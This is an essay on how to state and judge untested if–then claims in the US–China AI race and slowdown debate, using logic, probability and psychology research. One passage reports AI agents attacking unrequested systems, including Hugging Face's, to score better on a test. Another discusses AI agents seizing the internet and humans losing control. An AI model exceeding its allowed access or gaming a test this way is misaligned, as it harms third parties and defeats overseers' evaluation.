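# If–then claims in policy arguments when the condition never happened

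## Stating an if–then claim in full

An if–then claim, which logicians call a conditional, says that one thing will be true if another is. Policy arguments depend on such claims because anyone who recommends an action is claiming something about what will happen if it is or isn't taken. Examples include "If the central bank cuts its rate, prices will rise" and "If America slows down its AI development, China will win," which is a common claim in Washington. Often the condition after the "if" is never met, as when the bank holds its rate or America does not slow down. That doesn't show that the claim was false, as opponents often say, or put it beyond criticism, as its author often replies. Much of the confusion comes from wording the claim so loosely that nobody could tell what would count for or against it.

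The "if" part of the claim is its condition (the antecedent, in logic books) and the "then" part is its outcome (the consequent). A claim is untested when its condition has not come about, so it has not been directly checked against events. The claim also depends on background assumptions, the unstated circumstances that must hold for the condition to bring about the outcome. For example, "If you press the switch, the light will come on" assumes that the bulb works. The argument that a country must drop safety rules to stay ahead in AI is a close relative of the China claim. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) finds that this argument assumes that a burst of speed leads to a lasting lead, that safety rules slow developers down a lot, and that the lead makes the country safer on balance. He rejects all three assumptions. A reader who disagrees with him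 can still use the list to split a general dispute about racing into three narrower ones.

Tense also affects how an if–then claim can be checked. "If we slow down, China will lead" is a forecast whose condition may still come about, so a doubter can wait and see. "If we had slowed down, China would have led" is a counterfactual, an if–then claim about what would have happened under a condition that did not hold, and waiting can't settle it. In 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. A critic could reply at the time that if they paused, China would catch up. The companies did not pause, so anyone defending that critic today has to use the past tense. The critic had to guess what Chinese companies would achieve in those six months. Anyone can now look that up, but only for a world in which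 the American companies kept going.

Finally, a claim can be about one occasion or a whole class of them. "If America halts in 2027, China will overtake it" is a one-off claim. "Whenever the leader in a technology holds back, a rival overtakes it" is a general rule, which can be tested against the history of other technologies. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists technologies that countries have held back out of caution or ethics. One is human cloning and genetic modification. Many countries barely pursue it, although it could make them more competitive, and Grace knows of no explicit agreement to hold back. Such cases count against the general rule. They count much less against the one-off claim, because its defender can answer that AI is more useful than cloning and easier to justify.

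### Who argues for racing and who for a slowdown

A slowdown here means any deliberate delay or halt in developing the most capable AI, by one actor or by several. The best-known opponent of one is President Donald Trump, who told reporters in September 2026 that "Whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) also names Jensen Huang, head of the chip designer Nvidia, who considers the dangers overblown, and David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI. The view has supporters in both parties. Arbel and Tokson's *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) quotes the Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer: "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere". The opponents' main if–then claim is that if America slows down, China will win.

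Support for a slowdown now comes from inside the industry as well as from activists. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI to be improved more slowly. His rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. Groups such as PauseAI go further and want a halt under an international treaty. The main claim on this side is that if nobody slows down, we will lose control of AI.

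The two camps' positions on China are closer than their slogans. According to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026), Amodei holds that the US can slow down only to the extent that China will not catch up. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants much more than Amodei does, but in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) he writes that if talks with China fail, America should resume development "as slowly as possible without losing to China". Both men therefore accept some form of the racing side's claim, but they disagree about which form.

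### What "slows down" and "win" leave open

Some versions of the claim don't contain an "if". The headline of Leavy (2026), *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, means that if American companies carry out the plan, China will gain. But *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) sets out the plan in three steps, with different people doing the slowing in each. In the first, a single company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, which Anthropic has committed to do alone. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. In the third, democratic governments try to bring in authoritarian ones. If the third step succeeded, China would be restrained too, and the headline's claim would need a further argument to show why that is a gift.

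The first question is who slows down. Grace complains that people in this debate talk about what "we" should do without settling whether "we" means the United States, the people worried about AI safety, or the speaker and some friends. She points out that if America would gladly slow down if it weren't for China, then China is very well placed to propose that both do so.

The means of slowing AI matter as much. For Grace, slowing down includes a general cut in funding, a shift of effort from dangerous work to safer work, and a halt to one category of work until somebody shows it is safe. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make each model safe and having outsiders confirm it, not stopping training. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible. Proving that one of these would hand China the lead does not prove that the others would. According to Astral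 Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, the policy researcher David Manheim concluded after a 2023 debate on pausing AI that the terms in use had misled people, and that many critics had been attacking proposals the other side did not mean to make.

Whether a slowdown would help can depend on when it starts and how long it lasts. The 2023 open letter asked for six months. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly help, while Lifland thinks the job needs many years. Another proposal from the 2023 debate was a "surgical" pause, which would start just before AI becomes dangerous and last slightly less than the lead over the nearest rival. If the West is two years ahead, it can stop for just under two years and still arrive first. This works only if the West knows how far ahead it is, which the proposal's supporters admit is doubtful. Amodei believes that a pause made little sense in 2023, when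 models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks, but that slowing down makes sense now. These two claims are consistent because each is about a particular time and neither is a general rule about pauses.

People talk past each other most about whether America would pause alone or by agreement. In Scott Alexander's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, one speaker keeps proposing a pause that binds both America and China, and the other keeps replying that a pause by America alone would be a disaster. PauseAI does ask primarily for a treaty that China would also sign, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a halt, has written that he does not want any one country to stop and fall behind. But Alexander slightly overstates the case when his supporter of a pause says that almost nobody wants a unilateral one. Lifland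 proposes pausing first, partly to signal seriousness to China, and negotiating afterwards. That looks like a unilateral pause, if a temporary one, and critics can fairly object to it on those grounds.

The outcome, "win", is even vaguer than the condition, "slow down". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces two meanings through recent American policy. Under President Biden, many officials took winning to mean being first to reach artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most mental work, and gaining lasting dominance from it. For Sacks, winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack". Different countries could win in each sense. If a Chinese company built the best model in the world while most countries went on using American chips and software, China would have won in the first sense and America in the second. Anthropic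 writes of democracies "leading", so that they can shape the rules for AI. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what leading means: on which capabilities, by how much and for how long. Arbel and Tokson argue that the competition has no finish line. If they are right, "China will win" has no definite meaning without a measure and a date.

Finally, a full statement specifies how likely the outcome would be if the condition were met. "China will win" sounds close to certain. Vice President JD Vance, in the remark that Arbel and Tokson quote, said only that a pause for safety *could* leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Given the stakes, a 5% chance of that might be reason enough to keep going, but a claim of 5% takes different evidence to support or undermine than a claim of 90%. A full statement also specifies how likely the same outcome would be if the condition were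 not met. If China has a 30% chance of taking the lead whether or not America slows down, the 30% forecast is accurate but gives no reason against slowing down.

### Three exact versions

The slogan can become many different claims, depending on how these gaps are filled. In the three examples used here, the outcome is that on December 31, 2028, a Chinese company has the most capable AI model in the world, by a benchmark index that both sides name in advance. Each speaker gives this at least a 70% chance with the slowdown and a much lower chance without it. The dates and percentages are only illustrative.

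- The halt version: if every American company stops training models more capable than its current best for six months from January 1, 2027, while Chinese companies carry on, China will lead.
- The testing version: if American law obliges the largest AI companies to test their models for dangerous abilities and report the results, adding up to 2% to the cost of training, while Chinese companies have no such duty, China will lead.
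- The agreement version: if America and China both stop such training for two years from January 1, 2027, and each lets the other inspect its data centers, China will lead.

Suppose we learn that the best Chinese model is four months behind the best American one. This matters a lot for the halt version, because a six-month halt is longer than the whole lead. It also makes a Chinese lead in 2028 somewhat more likely under the testing version, but it would do the same if America passed no law, so it hardly shows that testing would cause that lead. In the agreement version, neither country trains during the pause, so a four-month gap at the start is still roughly four months at the end, provided both keep their word.

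Other facts affect different versions of the claim. Arbel and Tokson argue that Chinese companies advance partly by learning from American ones. OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. To the extent that Arbel and Tokson are right, an American halt would slow China as well, which weakens the halt version somewhat. The testing version isn't affected, because American companies would still release models for others to learn from. A reliable way to find hidden data centers would matter a great deal, but only to the agreement version.

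The agreement version also needs a clause about chip factories. A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that a pause in training would give China time to catch up in making chips, unless the agreement covered the factories too. This is a good objection to a pause in training alone, but it doesn't apply to an agreement that includes the factories. Such an agreement would, however, be harder to negotiate and police.

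### The cost of safety rules, and whether small delays matter

The testing version is the easiest of the three to quantify, and Alexander tries to do so in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He considered the most discussed proposals of the time, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which mostly call for the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already ran similar tests on yearly budgets that he put at $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work. He put the likely cost of training GPT-6, then still to come, at $25 billion to $75 billion. The tests would therefore add about a thousandth to the cost of training, or less at the upper figure.

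People at AI companies told Alexander that the real burden would be complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, about 1% of the cost of training. He added perhaps another 1% for the next round of demands, such as outside audits and a way to verify where chips are. He estimated that America had ten times as much compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI) as China. If each training run costs 2% more, the same money buys a run about 9.8 times as large as China's biggest, instead of ten times. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the compute advantage at about nine to one, so Alexander's estimate still roughly holds.

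He equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. If the lead grows with the logarithm of the advantage, losing 2% of the advantage shortens the lead by a little under 1%, or roughly three to six days.

These are one writer's guesses, based on two budgets and some conversations. The most important step, from a thousandth to a hundredth, relies on the conversations. The guesses could be wrong by a factor of five without changing the conclusion much. They don't cover laws that make a company wait. If a regulator can hold a finished model for three months, the delay is three months, however cheap the tests are. They also leave out rules on the use of AI in schools, hospitals and businesses, where Alexander thinks regulation could make America lose its lead. He suspects that safety rules might even help, because SB 53 requires companies to report how they protect their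 models from theft, and China is one of the more likely to steal them.

The opposing argument is that even a short delay is dangerous in this kind of contest. In *AI Race*, a response to the 2023 letter, Prasad and Welch distinguish definite races from indefinite ones. A marathon is definite because it has a finish line, the winner stays the winner, and it does not matter who was ahead halfway. The naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War was indefinite. Neither country could win it for good, but each feared what the other might do during any period of weakness. Prasad and Welch think AI is an indefinite race. If China drew level for a while and its leaders did not expect that to last, they might move against Taiwan while they could. Prasad and Welch also think the gap between the two economies could widen exponentially if China reached economically transformative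 AI first.

These writers agree with Arbel and Tokson that AI has no finish line, but draw the opposite lesson. For Prasad and Welch, "winning" means never being behind, which is a stricter standard than leading at the end of 2028. America could fail it by slowing down, even if it later recovered. But their argument is about falling behind or drawing level, and a country with a lead of a year or more would do neither by losing six days. The argument therefore supports the halt version far better than the testing version. It supports the testing version only if the lead is already very small or the delays will add up.

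Alexander then considers the second possibility, that he is wrong by a factor of ten, so that each rule adds 10% to the cost of training, and that there will be ten such rules. Training would then cost twice as much and the tenfold advantage would shrink to fivefold, which he agrees could tip a close race. He replies that people who worry about this should worry first about chips. He cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that selling advanced American chips to China would cut the advantage to about twofold. This is a fair charge of inconsistency against those who oppose safety rules because of China but favor the sales, as he says Sacks does. It is a weak answer to someone who opposes both, because the smaller loss from safety rules could still do harm even if chip sales would cause a larger one.

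A stronger reason to care about days or weeks is that AI now helps to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Amodei reports that this has been speeding up progress across the industry since about the summer of 2026, after Alexander made his estimate. But faster progress does not by itself turn a short delay into a long one. If two countries improve at the same steady exponential rate and one is a week behind, it stays a week behind, although more progress happens in that week than before. The week decides the race only if the leader pulls away faster and faster, or can use a brief advantage to stop the other for good. Someone who thinks a 2% cost will lose the race probably believes one of these two things and should say which.

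### The claim about losing control

"If nobody slows down, we will lose control of AI" needs the same treatment, since its supporters also word it in several ways. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down". In if–then form, his claim is that if we do not coordinate to slow down, we will not survive. The July statement that he and his colleagues signed, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, is milder, describing "a real risk" that AI will advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. In a text published by the New York State Assembly (2026), state lawmakers call coordinated pacing "likely the only" thing that can prevent a catastrophe, which strictly leaves open how likely a catastrophe is.

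Taken literally, the condition that nobody slows down would be false if one small company slowed down while all the others rushed ahead, and the claim would go untested. Presumably the speakers mean that too few companies or countries slow down, or that they slow down too little. "Lose control", like "win", can mean different things. Amodei's most immediate worry is that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Others mean that people would permanently lose the power to correct AI systems or switch them off, or that everyone would die.

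The same evidence can support two exact versions of an if–then claim to different degrees. The first version is that if no leading company limits the pace of its work before the end of 2027, there is at least a 10% chance that AI agents will seize a large part of the internet by then. The second is that if no company or government holds development back before AI surpasses people at nearly all work, people will more likely than not lose control of it permanently. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face's, to try to score better on a test. This is direct evidence for the first version because the agents already behaved in the way the forecast requires, though with less ability. It is weaker evidence for the second, which depends on whether methods of control keep up with far more capable systems.

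As with Vance's "could", the probability is easy to overstate. Grace reported in 2022 that the typical machine learning researcher in surveys gave AI a 5–10% chance of destroying humanity. That is alarming, but it doesn't justify saying that AI "will" destroy humanity. It also isn't the probability if nobody slows down, because the researchers were presumably considering every way the future might go, including those in which somebody does.

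The claim is also only half of a case for slowing down, which must show that slowing down would help. We might lose control if nobody slows down and still lose control if everybody does. Amodei supplies the other half by saying that the risk could fall greatly if a slowdown buys a year or two and developers use the time to make AI safer. Lifland does not believe a year or two would make the risk very small. He thinks that will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and that such a long slowdown would therefore probably need China's agreement.

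## Why a false condition does not make the claim false

According to the halt version of the China claim, a six-month American halt from January 2027 would leave a Chinese company in the lead at the end of 2028. Suppose there is no halt, and the American companies train throughout 2027 and still lead at the end of 2028. This would not prove the claim wrong, though opponents may say it does, because the claim predicted a Chinese lead only if there was a halt.

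Logicians examine such cases with a truth table, which lists every combination of truth and falsity for the parts of a claim. An if–then claim has two parts, so its table has four lines. In a standard example from Dorothy Edgington's *Indicative Conditionals* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001, revised 2025), somebody points at a wire and tells you that if you touch it, you will get an electric shock. The last three columns of the table for this claim give the verdicts on three readings of "if".

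| You touch the wire | You get a shock | Material reading | Closest-case reading | Suppositional reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | true | true | borne out |
| yes | no | false | false | refuted |
| no | yes | true | true or false, depending on the wire | more or less credible, depending on the wire |
| no | no | true | true or false, depending on the wire | more or less credible, depending on the wire |

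The claim "If you touch the wire, you will feel a shock" is wrong if you touch the wire and feel nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals*, a true condition with a false outcome makes an ordinary if–then claim false in every logic that treats such claims as true or false. Edgington (1986), in *Do Conditionals Have Truth Conditions?*, argues that such claims are not strictly true or false, but she too holds that a true condition with a false outcome is enough to refute one.

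This applies to claims stated without hedging. "If you touch the wire, you will probably get a shock" can still be true after one harmless touch. Likewise, the halt version gives a Chinese lead at least a 70% chance, so a halt followed by an American lead would count against the forecast without refuting it.

Most theorists count the claim as true when both parts are true, but a few also want a connection between the parts. They would hesitate to call the claim true if America halted but China took the lead because an earthquake had destroyed America's data centers.

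In the last two lines you leave the wire alone, but that does not make the claim false on any of the three readings. (Leaving the wire alone does not guarantee that you will avoid a shock either, since a faulty toaster could give you one. To think it does is the fallacy of denying the antecedent.) The readings differ on what to say about the claim instead.

### The material reading

On the material reading, an if–then claim is false when its condition is true and its outcome is false, and true in every other case. The warning "If you touch the wire, you will get a shock" is therefore true if you never touch the wire, even if the wire is really a piece of string. Philo of Megara proposed this reading in antiquity, and Gottlob Frege made it part of modern logic in 1879.

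The material reading has more support than this example suggests. If somebody says of a figure you can't see, "If it's a square, it has four sides," the claim is true whether the figure is a square, some other rectangle or a triangle. Those cases cover every line of the table except the one with a true condition and a false outcome. If the truth of the two parts settles the truth of the whole, as it does with "and" and "or", then every other if–then claim on those three lines must also be true. A second argument involves a bag of two balls, when all you know is that at least one is red. That seems enough to conclude that if the first isn't red, the second is, and on the material reading it is.

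This reading makes far too many claims true. If America never slows down, "If America slows down, China will win" is true, and so is "If America slows down, China's AI industry will collapse within a week." A true outcome also makes a claim true, whatever its condition. If China wins, it is true that China will win if America slows down and that China will win if America speeds up. Philosophers call these results the paradoxes of material implication. W. V. Quine pointed out that they are worse for counterfactuals, which would all be true because their conditions are false. On this reading, an author who defends an untested claim on the basis that its condition never happened could defend the opposite claim equally well.

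In lectures in 1967, H. P. Grice defended the material reading by arguing that a statement can be true but misleading. Suppose you know that John is in the pub and that he never goes near a library. Someone asks where he is, and you say he is either in the pub or in the library. This is true, but your listener will assume that you don't know which. On Grice's view, "If he's not in the pub, he's in the library" is misleading in the same way, and true as long as John is in the pub. David Lewis gave a similar example. If I tell you that you won't eat some delicious, harmless mushrooms and live, and you trust me and leave them alone, I haven't lied. Grice could therefore say that a warning about a dead wire is true if nobody touches it, and that the speaker's fault was to give it without a good reason.

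Edgington replies that the problem concerns what people believe as well as what they say. She imagines an opinion poll before a British election. A respondent thinks that Labour will lose, and he rejects the claim that if Labour wins, the next government will dismantle the National Health Service. He seems perfectly sensible, but on the material reading he has contradicted himself, because the claim is false only if Labour wins and the next government does not dismantle the health service. This is like agreeing that a thing is red and square and then denying that it is red. Grice's rules of conversation can't explain why the respondent seems sensible, since the pollster only wants to know what he thinks.

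Her argument depends on the respondent being unsure. Someone who is 100% certain that Labour will lose has little use for thoughts that begin "if Labour wins", but someone who is 90% certain still has plenty of use for them. On the material reading, that person must be at least 90% sure of every claim that begins this way, however silly. This is a serious defect when the reading is applied to policy claims, because so many of them have conditions that both sides think unlikely. People who reasoned this way could not tell a good warning about an improbable slowdown from a bad one.

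The material reading still has able defenders, including Timothy Williamson, who argued for it in a 2020 book. He agrees that people judge if–then claims by supposing the condition, but thinks this is a useful shortcut that sometimes fails. In one of his examples, two engineers at a damaged nuclear plant each see a different warning light. If the detector is working, all the lights are red when the core is overheating and green when it isn't. If the detector is broken, each light is red or green at random. One engineer sees a red light and reports that if the detector is working, the core is overheating. The other sees a green light and reports that if the detector is working, the core is not overheating. Neither has made a mistake. A controller who trusts both can't suppose that the detector is working and accept both conclusions about the core. On the material reading, both reports can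 be true, and together they correctly show that the detector is broken.

Edgington accepts the example but thinks it unusual. In her own example, a doctor tells you it is unlikely that if you catch a certain virus, you will be seriously ill. On the material reading, the doctor has implied that you will probably catch it, because the claim can be unlikely only if its condition is likely. Nobody would draw that conclusion. Similarly, if one analyst says that China will lead if America slows down, and another says that it won't, we would usually assume that they disagree about China, and would not infer that America is going to keep racing.

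The most recent defense, *In Defence of the Material Conditional* (Gheorghiu, 2026), argues more narrowly that the reading is correct for general rules, those that can be reworded with "whenever". Its main example is "If the barometer needle falls, then there will be a storm." On a day when the needle is steady, the condition is false, but nobody thinks that this bears on the rule. The rule describes a general connection between barometers and storms, both of which are affected by a drop in air pressure, rather than what happened that day.

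Gheorghiu explains this by separating two kinds of truth. A claim is true within a theory if it follows from the theory's assumptions, as the barometer rule follows from meteorology. It is true in a model if it fits one complete description of how things stand, such as one day's weather. The truth table applies to each model separately. The rule follows from the theory if there is a storm in every model the theory allows where the needle falls. He thinks the paradoxes seem absurd only because people check a rule against one day's facts when they should check it against a theory.

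This is a good account of general rules. It explains why a day on which the needle stayed still is not evidence against the barometer rule, "Whenever the needle falls, the sun will shine", and it doesn't treat that day as evidence for the rule either. But Gheorghiu's defense does little to defend a one-off claim such as the halt version, unless that claim rests on a general rule about technological leaders and their rivals.

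### The closest-case reading

Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1968 that we judge an if–then claim by imagining a situation in which the condition holds and which otherwise differs as little as possible from the actual one. The claim is true if the outcome holds there and false if it doesn't. To judge the warning about the wire, we imagine that you touched it and everything else stayed the same. The warning was true if the wire was live and you were not wearing rubber gloves, because you would get a shock, and false if the wire was dead. David Lewis worked out a similar account in 1973, but applied it only to counterfactuals and kept the material reading for ordinary if–then claims.

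Under the closest-case reading, the truth of an untested claim depends on facts that people can often check, for instance with a voltmeter. This reading also fits how people talk afterwards. In another of Edgington's examples, I warn you that if you go into a building, you will get hurt. You stay outside, and then the roof collapses. I can fairly say that if you had gone in, you would have been hurt. You never went in, but the collapse supports my warning about as strongly as evidence could.

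The warning in that example keeps its meaning when "will" becomes "would have", but the same change can alter the meaning of other claims. Anyone who knows that somebody shot President Kennedy accepts that if Oswald didn't kill him, someone else did, but only people who believe that a second killer was waiting accept that if Oswald hadn't killed him, someone else would have. An author who restates an old claim as a counterfactual should check that its meaning hasn't changed.

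The weak point of this reading is the idea of the most similar situation. *Possible Worlds Truth Table Task*, by Skovgaard-Olsen, Collins and Klauer, cites Quine's example of Julius Caesar commanding in the Korean War. One can argue that Caesar would have used the atomic bomb, if we hold fixed the weapons of 1950, or catapults, if we hold fixed the weapons he knew. An American halt raises the same problem. We could hold fixed what Chinese companies actually achieved in 2027 and 2028. Or, if Arbel and Tokson are right that those companies learn from American models, we could hold that dependence fixed and conclude that the Chinese results would have been worse.

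A puzzle about straws, which Edgington credits to James Studd, exposes a different problem. You are about to pick one of 100 straws. Ninety are 10 cm long, one is 11 cm and nine are 20 cm. How likely is it that if your straw is longer than 10 cm, it is shorter than 15 cm? Only one of the ten longer straws is shorter than 15 cm, so the natural answer is 10%. On the closest-case reading, the answer seems to be 91%. There is a 90% chance that you pick a 10 cm straw. The most similar situation in which your straw is longer is then presumably one in which it is 11 cm, which makes the if–then claim true. The claim is also true if you pick the 11 cm straw, which adds the other 1%.

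The China claim can go wrong in the same way. The slowdown most like what actually happened is presumably a tiny one, perhaps a single company releasing a single model a week late, which would not have put China in the lead. So "if America had slowed down, China would have led" would be false, even if every serious slowdown would have put China ahead. Specifying who slows down and for how long, as in the halt version, removes most of this problem, but a six-month halt could still come about in many ways, some of which might be equally close to what happened. If the outcome differs between them, Stalnaker counts the claim as neither true nor false, which is less informative than an estimate of how often the outcome would follow.

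### The suppositional reading

Frank Ramsey described another approach in 1929. He wrote that when two people argue about whether q will happen if p does, and neither knows whether p will happen, they are "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and arguing about q on that basis. In what philosophers call the Ramsey test, you suppose the condition holds, change your other beliefs only as much as that requires, and ask how likely the outcome now seems. Ernest Adams developed the idea into a full theory from 1965 onwards, and Edgington has been its best-known defender since.

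To apply the test to the wire, you suppose that you touch it and judge how likely a shock is. If you know that the wire feeds a lamp that is on, a shock seems very likely, so the warning is credible. The warning stays credible if you then decide not to touch the wire, because your decision is not evidence about the current. It stops being credible if you learn that somebody had switched off the power. On this reading, accepting the warning means finding a shock likely on the supposition that you touch the wire, and no further fact makes the warning true or false when you don't touch it.

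The measure of credibility is the conditional probability, that is, the probability of the condition and the outcome together, divided by the probability of the condition:

P(outcome, given condition) = P(condition and outcome) ÷ P(condition)

Suppose that 70% of the balls in a bag are red and that 42% are red with a black spot. Then the probability that a ball has a black spot if it is red is 42 ÷ 70, or 60%. Edgington warns against assuming that we must reach such judgments by doing this division. You can be confident that public spending will rise if Labour wins without having thought about Labour's chances. It would be absurd to have to work out how likely you are to do something before judging what would happen if you did it. A president who is considering a slowdown needs to know what would follow from one, whatever the odds that he will order it.

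Ramsey added that if the condition turns out false, these degrees of belief are "rendered void", much as a conditional bet is void when its condition fails. Bruno de Finetti independently reached a similar view in the 1930s and put a third value, neither true nor false, in the two lines of the truth table where the condition is false. Richard Jeffrey later proposed filling those lines with the conditional probability. The two proposals are more compatible than they may seem, because an untested warning may be neither true nor false and still have been sensible or foolish.

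The formula works only if the condition has some chance of being true, because otherwise it divides by zero. Once everyone knows that there was no halt, people stop saying "if America halts in 2027" and say "if America had halted" instead. Adams suggested judging such a claim by the probabilities that were reasonable before anyone ruled the condition out. That works well when no relevant evidence has emerged since. But the roof's collapse is evidence that nobody had at the time of the warning, and anyone judging the claim later would be foolish to ignore it.

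### The readings compared in numbers

The gap between the material and suppositional readings is largest when the condition is unlikely. Suppose a slowdown has a 5% chance, and China would lead in 40% of slowdowns. Out of 100 equally likely futures, 95 have no slowdown, two have a slowdown in which China leads, and three have a slowdown in which China doesn't lead.

On the material reading, "If we slow down, China will lead" is false only in the three futures where we slow down and China does not lead, so its probability is 97%. "If we slow down, China will not lead" is false only in the two futures where we slow down and China leads, so its probability is 98%. Someone who reasoned this way should be almost sure of both claims. On the suppositional reading, we ignore the 95 futures without a slowdown and look at the other five. China leads in two of those, so the first claim has a probability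 of 40% and the second 60%.

Edgington's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the formula that connects the two readings:

P(material claim) = P(condition is false) + P(condition) × P(outcome, given condition)

Here that is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.97. Nearly all of this total comes from the first term, which has nothing to do with China. In the table below, the 40% stays fixed and only the chance of a slowdown changes.

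| Chance of a slowdown | "China will lead", material | "China will not lead", material | "China will lead", suppositional | "China will not lead", suppositional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 40% | 60% |
| 5% | 97% | 98% | 40% | 60% |
| 50% | 70% | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 100% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 60% |

On the material reading, a president could make both the warning about China and the opposite claim almost certain by promising never to slow down. Edgington gives the example of a road that has a 20% chance of becoming impassable if it snows. As the chance of snow falls from 50% to 25%, the material probability of "if it snows, the road will be impassable" rises from 60% to 80%, although nothing about the road has changed. Williamson answers that supposing the condition errs on the side of caution by giving lower figures than the true ones. Edgington finds it hard to see why people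 should become more cautious as snow becomes less likely.

To calculate the probability on the closest-case reading, we would also have to know, for each of the 95 futures without a slowdown, what would have happened in the most similar future with one.

### Lewis's triviality result

In 1976 David Lewis proved that no statement has a probability equal to the conditional probability in every possible state of opinion. So we can't in general treat the 40% as the probability that the statement "if we slow down, China will lead" is true. Philosophers call Lewis's finding the triviality result, because the two probabilities could always match only for someone with trivially simple opinions, who gave a chance to at most two mutually exclusive possibilities. The example already has three: a slowdown with a Chinese lead, a slowdown without one, and no slowdown.

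Lewis's proof is algebraic, but Edgington reaches the same conclusion with almost no algebra. Suppose there were such a statement, L. Either L is true in every future except those where America slows down and China doesn't lead, or it is false in some other futures too.

If L is true in all those futures, its probability in the example is at least 97%, much higher than the conditional probability of 40%. If L is false in some of them, consider a woman who is certain that America won't slow down without China taking the lead, but who has no idea whether America will slow down. Her conditional probability is 100%, because China leads in every slowdown she considers possible. But she can't be certain of L, because the futures she considers possible may include some in which L is false, so the probability of L again doesn't match the conditional probability.

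Philosophers have drawn different lessons from this. Adams and Edgington keep the link between if–then claims and conditional probability, but deny that such claims state facts. Stalnaker and Lewis gave up that link in order to hold that the claims do state facts. In 2012, Richard Bradley kept both ideas by making a claim's truth depend on two situations, the actual one and one in which the condition holds. *Conditionals Based on Selection Functions, Modal Operators and Probabilities* (2025) notes that work on the problem continues. None of this makes untested claims empty or immune to evidence. But if Adams and Edgington are right, two people who agree about everything that bears on how likely a Chinese lead was, given a halt, would learn nothing more by asking whether the claim was "really" true.

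### What people say when the condition is false

Psychologists have studied these judgments since 1966, when Peter Wason observed that people often call an if–then claim with a false condition irrelevant, although it counts as true in textbook logic. *The Psychology of Uncertainty and Three-Valued Truth Tables* (Baratgin, Politzer and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which 58 Japanese students looked at pictures of chips that were round or pointed and red or blue. Some pictures hid the shape or the color. For each picture, the students judged whether "If the chip is round, then it is red" was certainly true, certainly false or neither.

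When both shape and color were visible, the most common pattern was de Finetti's, which 37.9% of the students followed. They called the claim true of a round red chip, false of a round blue chip, and neither true nor false of any pointed chip. Only two students (3.4%) followed the material reading. Another 31% seem to have taken "if" to mean "if and only if". A further 22.4% treated the claim as if it meant "the chip is round and red", so they called it false of any pointed chip. Saying that the China claim is false because America never slowed down is the same mistake.

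The answers depend on the options experimenters offer. *Is the truth table task mistaken?* (2012) describes an experiment with four options, in which about a third of the judgments were "undetermined" and another third "irrelevant". Participants with higher intelligence scores chose these two options more often, so these judgments probably don't come from confusion. But Skovgaard-Olsen and colleagues cite a 2010 meta-analysis by Walter Schroyens in which "irrelevant" was a minority answer overall. It was the most common answer only when both parts of the claim were false and the task expressed this indirectly, for instance by showing a blue chip where the claim mentioned a red one.

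Their own three experiments, with 211, 222 and 155 participants, gave people more information to judge from. Participants saw pairs of photographs, such as a kitchen with a fruit bowl and a railroad station with a warning sign. Later they saw only the kitchen and judged claims about what would have been in the picture if it had been of the station. They most often answered "true" for the warning sign and "false" for the fruit bowl. They were judging by the photograph they could no longer see, as the closest-case reading requires.

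When the claims began "if this is" instead of "if this had been", the answers were more mixed. Only the closest-case reading fitted the overall pattern in the first two experiments, while the material reading and de Finetti's table both fitted badly. The closest-case reading's success should be discounted somewhat, because the researchers adjusted its predictions to whether each participant took "this" to mean the missing photograph or the visible one, but made no such adjustment for the rival tables. No single reading explained the differences between individuals.

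Wang and Zhu (2019), in *Evidence for the Jeffrey Table*, offer a good explanation of why some people answer "neither" and others don't. They argue that the earlier experiments gave people no way to judge how likely the outcome was, given the condition. If all you know is that a chip is pointed, you can't say whether it would have been red if it had been round. Wang and Zhu therefore told 80 Chinese students what was in a pack of 200 cards, and then which card somebody had drawn from it. Forty of the students heard that the card was square and red. When 90 of the 100 round cards in the pack were red, these students gave "if the card is round then it is red" an average credibility of 63%. When only 60 were red, the average fell to 43%.

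The material reading requires a rating of 100% for both claims, but nobody gave either claim 100%. The averages were also well below 90% and 60%, and they were even lower among the other 40 students, who heard that the card was square and blue. The conditional probability influenced the students' answers, but they did not simply report it.

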